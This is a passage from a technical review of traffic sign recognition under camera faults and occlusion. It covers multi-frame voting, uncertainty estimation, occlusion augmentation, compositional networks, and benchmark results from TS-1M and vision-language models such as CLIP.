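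Even after training on all 13 faults, the network scored under 46% accuracy at the worst brightness level. Networks trained on faults coped well with very dark images, but their accuracy on the Italian and Belgian signs still dropped once the brightness level rose above 1.5, where 1 is the original image. If the level multiplies each pixel value, the cause is again clipping. At level 15, even black digits with a pixel value of 20 would exceed the maximum of 255.

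The team also tried to explain why some networks were more robust, using LIME, a program that hides parts of an image and records how the network's answer changes. In the 2022 study, AlexNet often performed best under severe faults. LIME showed that it used features scattered over the whole sign, while InceptionV3 relied on a small area that one scratch could cover. In the 2023 study, the networks trained on faults did better than the ordinary ones, but LIME showed that they used fewer and stronger features. The two explanations conflict, and each is based on a handful of pictures.

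### Why several frames can be better than one

The second remedy uses the fact that a car takes many pictures of each sign. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of frames and its errors on different frames are independent. The car takes five frames and accepts the majority answer. The majority is right if at least three frames are right, which has a probability of

10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942.

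If errors were independent across frames, a majority vote over five frames would cut the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But frames of one sign share the same branch or the same glare. Suppose that on three approaches out of four the view is clear and 95% of frames are classified correctly, while on the fourth a branch partly hides the sign and only 35% are. The average is still 80%, but the majority is right on 99.9% of the clear approaches and 23.5% of the obstructed ones, or 80.8% overall. Voting gains less than one percentage point overall and lowers accuracy on the obstructed approaches.

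The Florence team used a more flexible method than voting. Atif, Zoppi and colleagues had developed it on undamaged images in *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* (2022). A network first gives a probability for every class in each frame, which makes 24 numbers for three frames and eight classes. A second, simpler classifier uses these numbers to choose the final answer. It can learn from examples how to weigh them, for instance that one high-probability prediction outweighs two less certain ones. The window slides along the track as each new frame replaces the oldest. The network has to process only the new frame, because the program stores its earlier outputs.

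On clean images, windows of two or three frames reached 100% on all three collections. But the Italian test set has only 123 tracks, so if each track counts as one independent trial, a perfect score there is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%.

When faults were added to the images, using a window of three frames improved recognition a great deal on the German signs and less on the Italian ones. These networks had trained only on clean images, and the figures are again for the worst version of each fault.

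| Correct answers (%) | German, one frame | German, three frames | Italian, one frame | Italian, three frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.2 | 93.1 | 35.9 | 49.0 |
| Condensation | 97.4 | 100 | 93.2 | 98.0 |
| Dirt | 97.0 | 100 | 84.5 | 95.0 |
| Broken lens | 46.9 | 88.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Dead pixels | 87.5 | 100 | 84.9 | 93.0 |
| Ice | 72.9 | 97.6 | 36.2 | 59.3 |
| Noise | 41.9 | 62.3 | 31.7 | 40.0 |

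The table is somewhat optimistic, because Atif and colleagues tried six types of second classifier and reported the best for each fault. On the Belgian signs, combining three pictures helped little. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 53.1% with the worst broken lens and did not rise with the worst noise. Those pictures show the sign from different angles at a single moment, so the sign does not get larger from one to the next.

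Training on faults usually worked better than the window. On the Italian signs, it reached 89.4% with the worst ice, compared with 59.3% for the window, and 94.8% with the worst broken lens, compared with 78.0%. Brightness was an exception, where training reached 45.8% and the window 49.0%. Neither study combined the two methods, although a car could use both.

### When driving on uncovers the sign

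Whether later frames show more of a sign depends mainly on how far the obstacle stands from it. For example, a sign 60 cm wide might be centred 4 metres to the right of the camera's path, with a tree trunk 40 cm wide standing 10 metres in front of the sign and centred 3.5 metres to the right of the path. When the car is 80 metres from the sign, the trunk is directly in line with the sign's centre and hides about three quarters of the sign's width. At 40 metres, the line of sight to the sign's centre passes half a metre to the left of the trunk's centre, and the whole sign is visible.

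If the obstruction is a leaf 20 cm in front of the sign instead of the trunk, the line of sight at the leaf's distance shifts by only 3 cm as the car drives from 80 metres to 20 metres. A leaf that covers the first digit at 80 metres therefore still covers most of it at 20 metres. Snow, mud or a sticker on the sign covers the same part throughout, though the uncovered parts may become easier to recognise as the image gets larger.

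Dirt on the lens stays in one place in the camera picture, while the sign moves towards the edge as the car approaches, so the sign often comes out from behind the dirt. The Florence overlays probably don't reproduce this effect, because the team applied them to the cropped sign images, which makes the overlays move with the sign. Glare from a low sun usually lasts until the road bends or something blocks the sun.

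The frames must also be far enough apart. At 50 km/h and 25 frames a second, a car moves only 1.1 metres between the first and third of three consecutive frames, so the view past the trunk hardly changes. The car takes 2.9 seconds, or about 72 frames, to drive the 40 metres needed to uncover the sign. A system that keeps a few widely spaced frames may therefore gain more than one that keeps the same number of consecutive frames.

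### Estimating the risk of error while driving

A car could also estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. Softmax values don't estimate this well on damaged images. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues instead use a separate program, which they call an uncertainty wrapper.

The wrapper estimates the network's uncertainty from conditions such as rain, darkness or dirt, without examining how the network works. A decision tree divides these conditions into groups, for example "heavy rain and dark". The developers then count the network's errors in each group on images set aside for testing, and add a safety margin. Suppose the network misread 80 of 1,000 such images in heavy rain and darkness. The observed error rate is 8%, and the upper limit at 99.9% confidence is about 11%.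 In the car, the wrapper attaches an uncertainty of 11% to any sign read in those conditions, even if the network's softmax score is 99%.

Groß and colleagues took 1,307 tracks from the German benchmark and added nine kinds of image degradation: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. They drew the combinations from 2.7 million situations based on German weather records and street locations. Only motion blur and artificial backlight could change within a track, which makes the test more realistic than one that degrades each frame separately.

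The network misread 7.89% of individual frames in series of ten. Majority voting over the frames seen so far lowered the average error rate to 5.57%. The rate fell to 3.69% by the tenth frame, partly because the sign had grown larger in the image. If each frame had a 7.89% chance of being misread, independently of the others, a vote over ten frames would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate was more than 35 times as high, because conditions such as rain or a dirty lens affected the whole series.

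The same dependence makes it hard to estimate how reliable a vote is. The team compared several ways of combining the uncertainties of single frames. The second column of the table below shows the results of three of them for frames with uncertainties of 20%, 10% and 5%. The third column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). Lower scores are better.

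| Rule | Combined uncertainty | Brier score | Result in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all values | 0.1% | 0.0490 | Far too confident |
| Take the lowest | 5% | 0.0481 | Slightly too confident |
| Take the highest | 20% | 0.0588 | Far too cautious |
| Wrapper for whole series | Learned from data | 0.0356 | No overconfidence measured |

Multiplying the frames' uncertainties is correct only if their errors are independent. The wrapper for whole series avoids that assumption by also giving its decision tree the number of frames in the track, the share that agree with the vote, the number of different answers so far, and the total certainty of the agreeing frames. The share of agreeing frames and their total certainty were enough to achieve the best score. In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper's estimated uncertainty was only 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. A car could therefore accept about two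 thirds of its readings with little risk and treat the rest more cautiously.

That confidence level may be too high. Each group in the tree needed at least 200 images, but 200 images in series of ten can come from only 20 series, and the team made 28 damaged versions of every track. If the calculation treats the images as independent, it underestimates the margin of error. The team found no overconfidence on a separate set of signs, which is reassuring, but those signs had the same kinds of simulated damage.

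A real car would also have to measure the conditions. In the experiment, software added the rain and dirt, so their strength was known exactly. Cars have rain and light sensors, but no sensor detects mud on a sign 50 metres away. The nine conditions did not include branches or other objects in front of the sign. Disagreement between frames can reveal some of these cases, but not when a leaf produces the same wrong digit in every frame.

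### What a car can do with a doubtful answer

The simplest response is to discard the frame and wait for a better one. Atif tested this by placing a failure detector in front of the networks trained on faults. The detector is a small classifier that learns which images the network is likely to misread, rejects those, and passes on the rest.

On the Italian signs, MobileNetV2 alone correctly classified 96.2% of a mixture of clean and faulty images. With the strictest detector, it correctly classified 98.2% of the images it received, but the detector rejected 4.2% of all images. These percentages imply that the detector removed about 1,000 of roughly 1,800 errors, along with about 1,000 images that the network would have classified correctly. A more lenient detector rejected 1.2% of images and raised accuracy to 97.1%. It removed only about 430 errors, but the network would have misclassified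 nearly three quarters of the images it rejected. *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition* (Atif, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compared five strategies on two collections and found the same trade-off, with detectors catching a large share of errors but also discarding usable images.

Losing one good frame in fifty matters little when the next arrives 0.04 seconds later. Losing every frame of a sign is more serious, and the detector is likely to reject them all if a dirty lens or thick ice affects the whole approach. The car then passes the sign without a reading and needs a fallback.

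When a car cannot read a speed-limit sign with enough certainty, it can leave the display blank or warn the driver that sign recognition is unavailable, which suits a system that only assists the driver. It can also use the limit stored in a map, or keep showing the previous limit, but the latter is risky if the unread sign sets a lower one. An automated car could slow gently to the lower of two likely limits until it has better evidence. Groß and colleagues leave this choice to the designers of the whole vehicle, because the acceptable uncertainty depends on how the car uses the result. An uncertainty of 5% may be tolerable for a dashboard icon but far too high for a system that controls the speed.

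## Real and simulated occlusion: an experiment of 2025

The simulated damage described so far did not include objects in front of the sign, such as a branch or a parked van. Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025), a team in Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, collected photographs of signs hidden by such objects and trained networks with and without them. In *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, they conclude that a training set must include real photographs of occluded signs. Networks trained with these photographs scored far higher than networks trained without them, but the experiment was too small and too loosely controlled to rule out that good simulation, or a mixture of real and simulated obstacles, would work as well.

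### The photographs and the results

Volunteers took 5,746 pictures of 26 types of sign in city streets. Some signs were fully visible, and others were behind trees, billboards or other objects. The largest pictures measure about 3,472 by 4,640 pixels, far larger than the crops from a car's camera. The team sorted the pictures by hand and published them, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

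Three types of sign make up 51.5% of the pictures and the ten rarest make up 4.4%, so the team used only 12 well-represented types and added images from a public collection. The types are give way, main road, no stopping, parking, bus stop, children, pedestrian crossing, speed hump, the 40 speed limit and three direction signs. Only one is a speed limit, so a network can label any sign with a red rim and a two-digit number "40" and be right. The test therefore can't show whether a leaf makes a network mistake a 30 for an 80.

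| Training images | Network | Test images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 visible signs | YOLO11x | Visible signs | 95% |
| 11,000 visible signs | YOLO11x | Occluded signs | 64% |
| Visible signs | EfficientNetB0 | Occluded signs | 56.25% |
| Visible signs | ResNet | Occluded signs | 52.08% |
| Visible signs with drawn-on shapes | YOLO11x and the team's own network | Occluded signs | 55% to 82% |
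| Visible and occluded signs | The team's own network | Not specified | 96% |
| Visible and occluded signs | VGG16 | Not specified | 99% |

YOLO11x, from a family of networks best known for detecting objects, failed mainly on signs that were more than 50% to 60% hidden. The team's own network has four convolutional layers followed by two hidden layers. The team also retrained all the layers of VGG16, an older convolutional network pretrained on other photographs, on signs.

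### Are real photographs essential?

The drop from 95% to 64% is the best evidence that training on visible signs is not enough, but obstacles may not explain all of it. The volunteers took only 5,746 pictures, so at least 5,254 of the 11,000 training images came from the public collection or were altered copies. If most of the visible test signs also came from that collection, the occluded ones were also photographed with different cameras and in different places.

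The results for EfficientNetB0 and ResNet are harder to interpret. In another trial, the team retrained only the output layer of these two networks, and they scored 50.63% and 51.9% even though the training images included occluded signs. The paper doesn't report whether the team trained the visible-only versions the same way, or how accurate those versions were on visible signs. The low scores of the visible-only versions may therefore come from the training method and not from a lack of occluded photographs.

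The paper also doesn't give the number of test images, which can be inferred only tentatively from the percentages. Scores of 56.25% and 52.08% fit 27 and 25 correct answers out of 48, though multiples of 48 would fit too. With 48 images, each result has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Likewise, 50.63% and 51.9% fit 40 and 41 correct answers out of 79. If the team tested its best networks on the same 79 images, the difference between 96% and 99% is two images.

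The paper also does not describe how the team divided the pictures between training and testing. Volunteers may have photographed the same sign several times. If some of those pictures went into training and others into the test, the accuracy would be inflated, as with random splits of the German benchmark. The team saw no evidence of overfitting in VGG16, but a test would not reveal whether the network had memorised particular signs if the same ones appeared in the training set.

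The simulated obstacles were squares, stripes and similar shapes that a program drew over visible signs. The paper reports only that the two networks trained on them scored from 55% to 82% on occluded signs, so readers can't tell whether the shapes helped or hurt YOLO11x. If it scored 82%, the shapes raised its accuracy from 64%, more than half of the way to its 95% on visible signs. If it scored 55%, they lowered its accuracy by 9 points.

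Besides real obstacles, the added photographs probably also gave the networks more pictures from the same phones, streets and seasons as the test images. To separate these effects, a researcher could train one type of network on four sets of equal size: visible signs only, visible signs plus simulated obstacles, visible signs plus real ones, and visible signs plus both. All four versions would classify the same occluded signs, from streets that appear in none of the training sets. Gimaletdinova and colleagues did not try mixed training, but they suggest it for future work and do not rule out that some form of simulation could succeed.

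### Erasing parts of the training images

The simplest way to simulate an obstacle is to overwrite part of the image. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, introduced a procedure that remains in use. Each time the training program picks an image, it does the following:

1. With a probability of 50%, it leaves the image unchanged.
2. Otherwise it picks an area between 2% and 40% of the image and a ratio of height to width between 0.3 and 3.3.
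3. It places a rectangle of this size at a random position, and tries again if the rectangle extends past the edge.
4. It replaces every pixel inside the rectangle with a random value.

On a crop of 48 by 48 pixels, 20% of the area is 461 pixels. With a height-to-width ratio of 0.5, the rectangle is about 15 pixels high and 30 wide. The program draws a new rectangle each time, so a network that trains on the same image 25 times receives about 12 differently covered versions of it. It can't rely on any single part of the sign, because that part is sometimes covered.

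Zhong and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When random pixels covered half of each test image, the error rate was 75.04% after ordinary training and 56.36% after training with erasing. The method also reduced the error rate on intact images from 5.17% to 4.31%. Filling the rectangle with the average colour worked about as well (4.35%), while black (4.62%) and white (4.85%) helped less. The covered test images had the same kind of rectangle as the training images, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method handles signs covered by leaves.

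Cutout, a similar method, covers a square of fixed size with a single colour. In *Attention-Guided Lightweight CNN-Transformer Fusion*, Devgan, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a sign classifier for small in-car computers using Cutout, random masking, rotations, contrast changes and deliberately misleading noise.

If the erased rectangle covers the whole number on a speed-limit sign, the image keeps its label, such as "30", although nothing in it distinguishes a 30 from an 80. A few such images can usefully lower the network's confidence on unreadable signs, but many of them waste training time.

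### Pasting leaves and snow

A more realistic method pastes a cut-out photograph of an obstacle onto the sign. For each pixel, the program computes

x′ = a·o + (1 − a)·x,

where x is the sign, o is the obstacle and a is the obstacle's opacity. For a leaf, a is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, with intermediate values along the edge to avoid a hard seam. A thin layer of snow might have an opacity of 0.7 and a brightness of 230. It would change the white ground of the clean speed-limit sign from 200 to 221 and the black digits from 20 to 167. The gap shrinks from 180 steps to 54, so the same formula can simulate both a faint sign and a hidden one.

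Dineley, Natalia and Sudirman (2024), in *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning*, tested pasting obstacles onto 11 classes of German speed-restriction signs, ten with numbers and one for "no limit". Their program picked one of ten pictures of natural obstacles at random, scaled it to the desired share of the rectangle around the sign, rotated it and placed it inside the rectangle. The scaling factor is the square root of the share, so to cover 25% of the rectangle, the program makes the obstacle's sides half as long as the rectangle's. The team made test images in seven bands of coverage, from 1–10% to 61–70%, and compared four networks trained with and without pasted obstacles.

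Pasting helped with heavy occlusion but hurt with light occlusion. GoogLeNet gained 17% in the heaviest band and lost 2% in the lightest, where AlexNet and VGG19 lost about 15%. GoogLeNet began to benefit at 11–20% coverage, but ResNet50 did not until 41–50%. No network exceeded 90% in any band, which the team attributes to signs that cover only a few pixels.

Dineley and colleagues expected some loss on lightly covered signs, because the networks no longer specialise in clear ones. The class sizes in their training data suggest another cause. The original training set had 15 images of the 40 speed-limit sign, or 1.8% of the total. The augmented set had 910, or 15.7%, while only 4.0% of the test images showed that sign. This imbalance may have led the networks to predict "40" too often, and the many copies of those 15 images added little variety. Repeating the comparison with the same class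 proportions in both training sets would show how much of the loss comes from the obstacles.

The team also warns that a network might learn to recognise the ten obstacle pictures, since the program used the same ones for training and testing. The Florence studies of camera faults, which used 36 pictures of dirt, had the same weakness. Splitting both the signs and the obstacle pictures between training and testing would fix this, because every test image would then show an unfamiliar sign behind an unfamiliar obstacle.

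Another disadvantage of random placement is that most obstacles miss the features that distinguish one sign from another. Position also affects detection. In *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7* (2023), snow-like patches over the top of a stop sign defeated a detector, while the same amount at the bottom did not. A training program could place more of its obstacles over the digits and symbols, and put snow along the upper edge, where it tends to collect.

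### Rendering the whole scene

A third method models the sign and its surroundings in three dimensions and renders the picture a camera would take. It can compute shadows, perspective and blur together, whereas a leaf pasted onto an image often has the wrong lighting. It can also render the same sign with and without an obstacle to calculate exactly how much of the sign is hidden.

In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) rendered 105,500 images of 211 types of German sign. They trained a network on more than 200 worn signs from the city of Karlsruhe to generate realistic dirt, scratches and sticker remnants. They then placed the signs in scenes lit by 327 panoramic photographs and simulated lens blur, noise and exposure errors. Three quarters of the scenes contain a tree that can cast a shadow on the sign.

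A network trained only on these images classified 98.3% of real signs from the German benchmark correctly. Training on real images gave 99.9%, so the network trained on simulated images made 17 times as many errors (1.7% against 0.1%). Training on CATERED, an older and cruder simulation, gave 76.4%. Realistic surfaces and lighting seem to make a large difference, although the two simulations also differ in other ways.

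Most signs in the German benchmark are unobstructed, so these figures measure how well rendered images replace ordinary photographs. The trees mainly cast shadows, and Sielemann and colleagues want to add more objects that hide part of the sign. Rendering is a promising method for occlusion, but there will be no direct evidence that it works until someone tests such images on real covered signs.

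### Networks that ignore the obstacle

Augmentation changes the training images but not the network's design. Compositional networks, an approach from 2020, are designed to identify the obstacle and classify the object from its visible parts. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) developed one for vehicles in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* after finding that training with masked images had only a limited effect on recognition under real occlusion.

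The first layers are those of an ordinary convolutional network and produce a grid of features. The new part replaces the fully connected layers at the end. It sorts the features into recurring patterns, such as a piece of wheel or window, and learns where each pattern usually appears on each type of vehicle. It also learns an obstacle model from photographs without vehicles, which describes the patterns that can appear anywhere. For each grid cell, the network computes how well the features fit the class and how well they fit the obstacle model, and keeps the higher value:

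score for class y = sum over all cells p of max(E(p, y), O(p)),

where E is the fit to the class and O the fit to the obstacle model.

This rule could correct the earlier error on the 30 sign with a leaf over three of its four important cells. Suppose the features in each covered cell score −9 for a 30, −7 for an 80 and −4 for an obstacle, where higher means a better fit. An ordinary sum would favour 80 by 2 points per covered cell. The compositional network uses −4 for both classes, so the covered cells no longer affect the comparison. The one visible cell, on the 3, still favours 30 by 3 points, so the network classifies the sign as a 30.

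Kortylewski and colleagues tested their network on vehicles with pasted obstacles and on photographs of vehicles behind real ones, at up to 80% occlusion. They report that it beat standard networks by a large margin even when trained without occluded images, and improved further when they added some. Another design, which masks occluded features in the early layers, did poorly on the real obstacles. A follow-up with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), found that combining features that change little under occlusion with a step that discards the obstacle gave the best results. OASIC, the 2026 method that paints obstacles grey before classification, uses a similar idea with a transformer.

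Sanyal, Mohapatra and Dash applied the compositional approach to Indian traffic signs in 2024. According to Gimaletdinova and colleagues, the network has a compositional model in place of the final convolutional layers and does better than ordinary deep networks on partly covered signs.

Snow on a speed-limit sign looks much like the sign's white background, a problem that rarely arises with vehicles. If snow covers the left side of an 8, the cells there match a 3 very well, and nothing in them indicates an obstacle. The method should therefore work better with leaves than with snow or white stickers, though the vehicle tests can't confirm this.

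*Cognition based recognition of partially occluded traffic signs* (Mannan, Javed and colleagues, 2022) describes an older system that suppresses obstacles by colour. It brightens pixels that match the red or blue of a European sign, keeps strong edges in the middle and darkens most of the rest. It then uses a transform to break each small block of the image into waves, and describes the block by the plus and minus signs of the resulting numbers. A weak disturbance rarely changes these plus and minus signs, because adding a small number to a large one doesn't change the large one's sign. The final classifier is a support vector machine, a method that predates deep networks.

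The team tested the system on 1,903 images of Pakistani signs and 1,321 images based mostly on the German benchmark. Both sets mix real and simulated occlusion.

| Cause | Pakistani signs | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| Branches and leaves | 80% | 83% |
| Vehicles and poles | 76% | 69% |
| Advertising stickers and writing | 71% | 69% |
| Fading and wear | 81% | 86% |

The system worked better with foliage than with other obstacles, and it failed when more than half of the sign was hidden. Mannan and colleagues explain that leaves differ from signs in colour and texture, so the first step removes most of them. In the OASIC experiment, by contrast, foliage harmed a deep network's performance more than plain grey patches did. A filter that accepts only sign colours discards green leaves, but a deep network can respond to their edges. The filter would probably work less well with a red van behind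 or in front of the sign, because red is also a sign colour.

### Finding covered signs

Real photographs of covered signs are hard to collect because most signs are in good condition. Dineley and colleagues cite a 2007 survey in which about 2.3% of highway signs were damaged badly enough to need replacing. At that rate, a team would have to inspect about 43,000 signs to find 1,000 damaged ones. Occluded signs may be more or less common than damaged ones, depending on the season and the road.

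Mannan and colleagues drove along two Pakistani highways and collected about 1,000 images of occluded or worn signs. They also picked out the naturally occluded signs in the German benchmark, which costs less than new photography but yields only what the original camera recorded. Gimaletdinova and colleagues used volunteers, who could look for covered signs on their own streets. The volunteers collected as many as 1,243 pictures of one type of occluded sign but only seven of another.

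People who look for covered signs tend to notice those they can still recognise. They may miss a sign completely hidden by a hedge, or find it and not know how to label it. Leaving out such signs would make the test easier than real driving. Video reduces the problem, because a later frame often shows the whole sign and supplies the label for the earlier ones. A team can also return to the same sign in winter, when the branches are bare, and compare pictures with and without leaves, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the obstacle.

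### Labelling how much is hidden

An annotator can measure the degree of occlusion by tracing the visible part of the sign and comparing its area with that of the complete outline. This is easier for signs than for most objects because signs have standard shapes. For example, a round sign seen at an angle appears as an ellipse, which software can complete from part of the rim. Kortylewski and colleagues made the same comparison using existing outlines to group vehicles as 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% hidden.

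Results from different studies are comparable only if the studies measure occlusion against the same area. Dineley and colleagues divided the obstacle's area by that of the rectangle around the sign. A round sign fills 79% of the square around it, so an obstacle that covers 20% of the square can hide up to 25% of the sign.

Estimating the degree of occlusion by eye is faster but less consistent, and a model trained on such estimates inherits the inconsistency. For their five occlusion levels, Lazar and colleagues adapted DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled photographs, to traffic signs. The model was correct for 61% of the signs it placed at the 25% level, 52% of those it placed at the 50% level and 44% of those it placed at the 75% level. With its original weights frozen, it recognised 13% of the signs at the 75% level, compared with 36% after adaptation. Wider groups, such as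 fully visible, up to half hidden and more than half hidden, would probably be more reliable.

The model was better at the simpler task of separating occluded signs from clear ones. It detected 92% of the occluded signs but also flagged 26% of the clear ones as occluded. Of all the signs it flagged, 93% were occluded. That figure was so high only because nearly four fifths of the test signs were occluded, a proportion inferred from the published results.

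On ordinary roads, by contrast, most of the signs flagged as occluded would be clear. Suppose 50 of 1,000 signs are occluded. A model with the same error rates would flag 46 of them, along with 247 of the 950 clear signs, so only 16% of the flagged signs would be occluded. This would distort a comparison of a classifier's errors on occluded and clear signs. If the classifier misreads 20% of occluded signs and 1% of clear ones, its error rate on the flagged signs would be only about 4%, and occlusion would seem far less harmful than it is. The model is still useful for a first selection, because a person could find 92% of the occluded signs by checking only the 293 flagged images.

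Other recent systems record occlusion in words. *SignReasoner* (2026) gives separate yes-or-no answers for obstruction, blur and truncation, so researchers can count signs with more than one problem. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) describes a sign's condition using a model trained on images and text. For one stop sign, it lists "partially obstructed" under legibility but "unobstructed" under surroundings. Researchers should check a sample of such labels by hand before calculating error rates from them.

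### Scoring signs that are almost completely hidden

Some signs in a test set are so well hidden that no classifier could identify them. Lazar and colleagues use occlusion labels to filter out signs whose defining features are hidden, so that the test doesn't count unavoidable errors as failures of the system.

Including unreadable signs in a test can make the differences between classifiers look smaller. Suppose a test has 1,000 covered signs, 100 of which are unreadable. Classifier A identifies 95% of the readable signs and classifier B 90%, and both guess 30 of the unreadable ones correctly. On the readable signs, B makes twice as many errors as A. Over all 1,000 signs, A's error rate is 11.5% and B's is 16%, about 1.4 times as high.

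But cars will also encounter unreadable signs, and a confident wrong answer on one can be dangerous. Researchers can therefore report results on these signs separately and count how often the system answers confidently when it should give no answer. Excluding these signs from the test would reward a classifier that always guesses.

The degree of occlusion alone is a poor guide to which signs to set apart, since a small leaf over a digit can do more harm than a large branch over the rim. Masks of different shapes also leave different parts of a sign visible, even when they cover the same percentage of it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models trained on images and text, masks British signs either from the bottom up or in random blocks, and only the first method reliably preserves the text at the top. A more direct criterion is whether several people can name the sign from the crop alone.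 Like the people who tag conditions, they should decide without knowing the classifier's answers.

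## A million signs, and models trained with text

A team can also train on enough photographs of signs to include many small, faint and damaged ones. Zhao and colleagues took this approach with TS-1M, a collection of over a million images in 454 classes. They used it to compare 19 networks, four of which had already learned from pictures paired with text. One of these four, CLIP, was the most accurate, and its lead was larger on very small crops than on the full test set. However, TS-1M has no labels showing which signs are faint or covered, so the evidence on how such models cope with occlusion comes from smaller tests.

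### How the team built the collection

Zhao and colleagues combined published collections, including the German benchmark, with images from dataset-sharing sites, government open data and other public web pages. Because the sources used different lists of classes, the team compared the signs' graphics and legal meanings, merged classes that meant the same thing, and kept signs in separate classes if they differed in number, direction or type of vehicle. The collection therefore treats speed limits of 30 and 40 as different classes, unlike CURE-TSR.

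This produced about 975,000 images. Software then added about 293,000 altered copies, an increase of 30%. Of these copies, 40% are rotated, mirrored, scaled or shifted, 40% have altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, and 20% have added blur or noise. The team ruled out changes that would alter a sign's meaning.

Copies with altered brightness, contrast or colour make up only about 9% of the collection, and none of the copies simulates an obstacle. The paper doesn't compare training with and without the copies, so their effect is unknown. The team also added the copies before splitting off the test set, so nearly a quarter of the test images are probably altered copies.

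The training set has 1,033,947 images and the test set 233,611. All copies of an image went into the same set, but the paper doesn't describe a similar rule for images of the same physical sign. A random split would put near-identical images of the same German signs in both sets and inflate every network's score.

A stricter test avoids this problem. For each of ten source collections, the team retrained the networks without that collection and, in nine cases, without any other images from its region. With the German signs excluded from training, ResNet50 classified 94.9% of them correctly, and the best of the 19 networks 95.0%. Networks trained on the German benchmark itself exceed 99%. The comparison is rough, since the TS-1M networks covered 454 classes instead of 43, but it suggests even a huge foreign collection doesn't fully replace local photographs.

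### Three kinds of pretraining

All 19 networks started with weights from earlier training on other pictures. Ten, including ResNet50, ConvNeXt and a plain vision transformer (ViT), had been trained on ImageNet photographs with class labels. Of the five trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, MAE and SimMIM were trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and the other three to match altered copies of the same picture. The last four, CLIP, BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, are vision-language models, trained on pictures and text together.

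CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. During pretraining on 400 million captioned pictures, the networks learned to produce similar vectors for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for a picture and another picture's caption. To classify a sign, the program converts 454 phrases of the form "a photo of a [class name]" into vectors and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's.

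The training loss divides each of these similarities by a small learned constant, τ, and then applies the softmax function. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a crop has a similarity of 0.30 to the phrase for a 30 limit, 0.28 to the phrase for an 80 limit and much less to all others. The softmax values are then 88% and 12%, so a small difference in similarity can produce a confident answer.

Pretraining with text did not by itself make CLIP a usable sign classifier. Before training on signs, it classified only 6.6% of the TS-1M test images correctly. That rose to 9.7% when the phrases also described the usual scene and the traffic rule.

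### Accuracy on small crops

Zhao and colleagues selected the part of the test set they call "low-clarity" only by size, taking crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. It can include a distant sign in perfect light but not a large sign in fog or behind a branch. The test therefore measures the effect of low resolution rather than low contrast or occlusion.

| Network | Pretraining | All test images | Small crops |
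|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| BLIP | Pictures with text | 94.5% | 91.8% |
| ConvNeXt | Labelled pictures | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| SimMIM | Filling in hidden patches | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| LLaVA | Pictures with text | 94.1% | 89.3% |
| ResNet50 | Labelled pictures | 92.6% | 87.7% |
| ViT | Labelled pictures | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 91.6% | 83.3% |

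CLIP's error rate rises from 4.7% on the full test set to 6.9% on small crops, ConvNeXt's from 5.7% to 9.1%, and MAE's from 8.4% to 16.7%. The full test set includes the small crops, so the difference between small and large crops must be even greater.

CLIP's lead depends on the measure. On small crops, macro-averaged recall, which counts every class equally, is 88.4% for BLIP, 87.3% for ConvNeXt and 85.8% for CLIP. Some classes may have only a few small crops, which would make these averages unstable. On rare classes with crops of all sizes, CLIP leads ConvNeXt by 92.9% to 87.8%. The team doesn't report confusion matrices, so readers can't tell how often a network misclassified a small 30 sign as an 80.

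### Does text make up for missing detail?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that training with text gives a model prior knowledge that partly compensates for missing visual detail. CLIP's lead over ResNet50 grows from 2.7 points on all images to 5.5 on small crops. But ConvNeXt, which was not trained with text, also extends its lead over ResNet50, from 1.7 points to 3.2. In discussing its tests on held-out regions, the team cautions that architecture, pretraining data and retraining method could also contribute to CLIP's advantage.

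Model size explains little of CLIP's lead over ViT and MAE. All three use the same image network design, with about 87 million parameters, and the rest of CLIP's 150 million are mostly in its text network. The pretraining data differ much more. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million. CLIP's pictures came from the web and probably included many street scenes and poor photographs, and perhaps some of the public sign images that the team later used for testing.

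Not every model trained with text did well, either. BLIP-2 and LLaVA, with 3.8 and 7.1 billion parameters, both scored about 89% on small crops, below ConvNeXt, which has 50 million. But the team kept the two models' image networks frozen during retraining, which put them at a disadvantage.

Other studies also point to the pretraining data. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 versions of ten vision-language models on photographs shrunk to as little as 16 by 16 pixels. All 66 had learned from text, but their robustness varied widely. Larger versions were more robust. Versions pretrained on the DataComp-1B dataset generally did better than those pretrained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more image-text pairs, so the quality of the data seems to matter more than the quantity.

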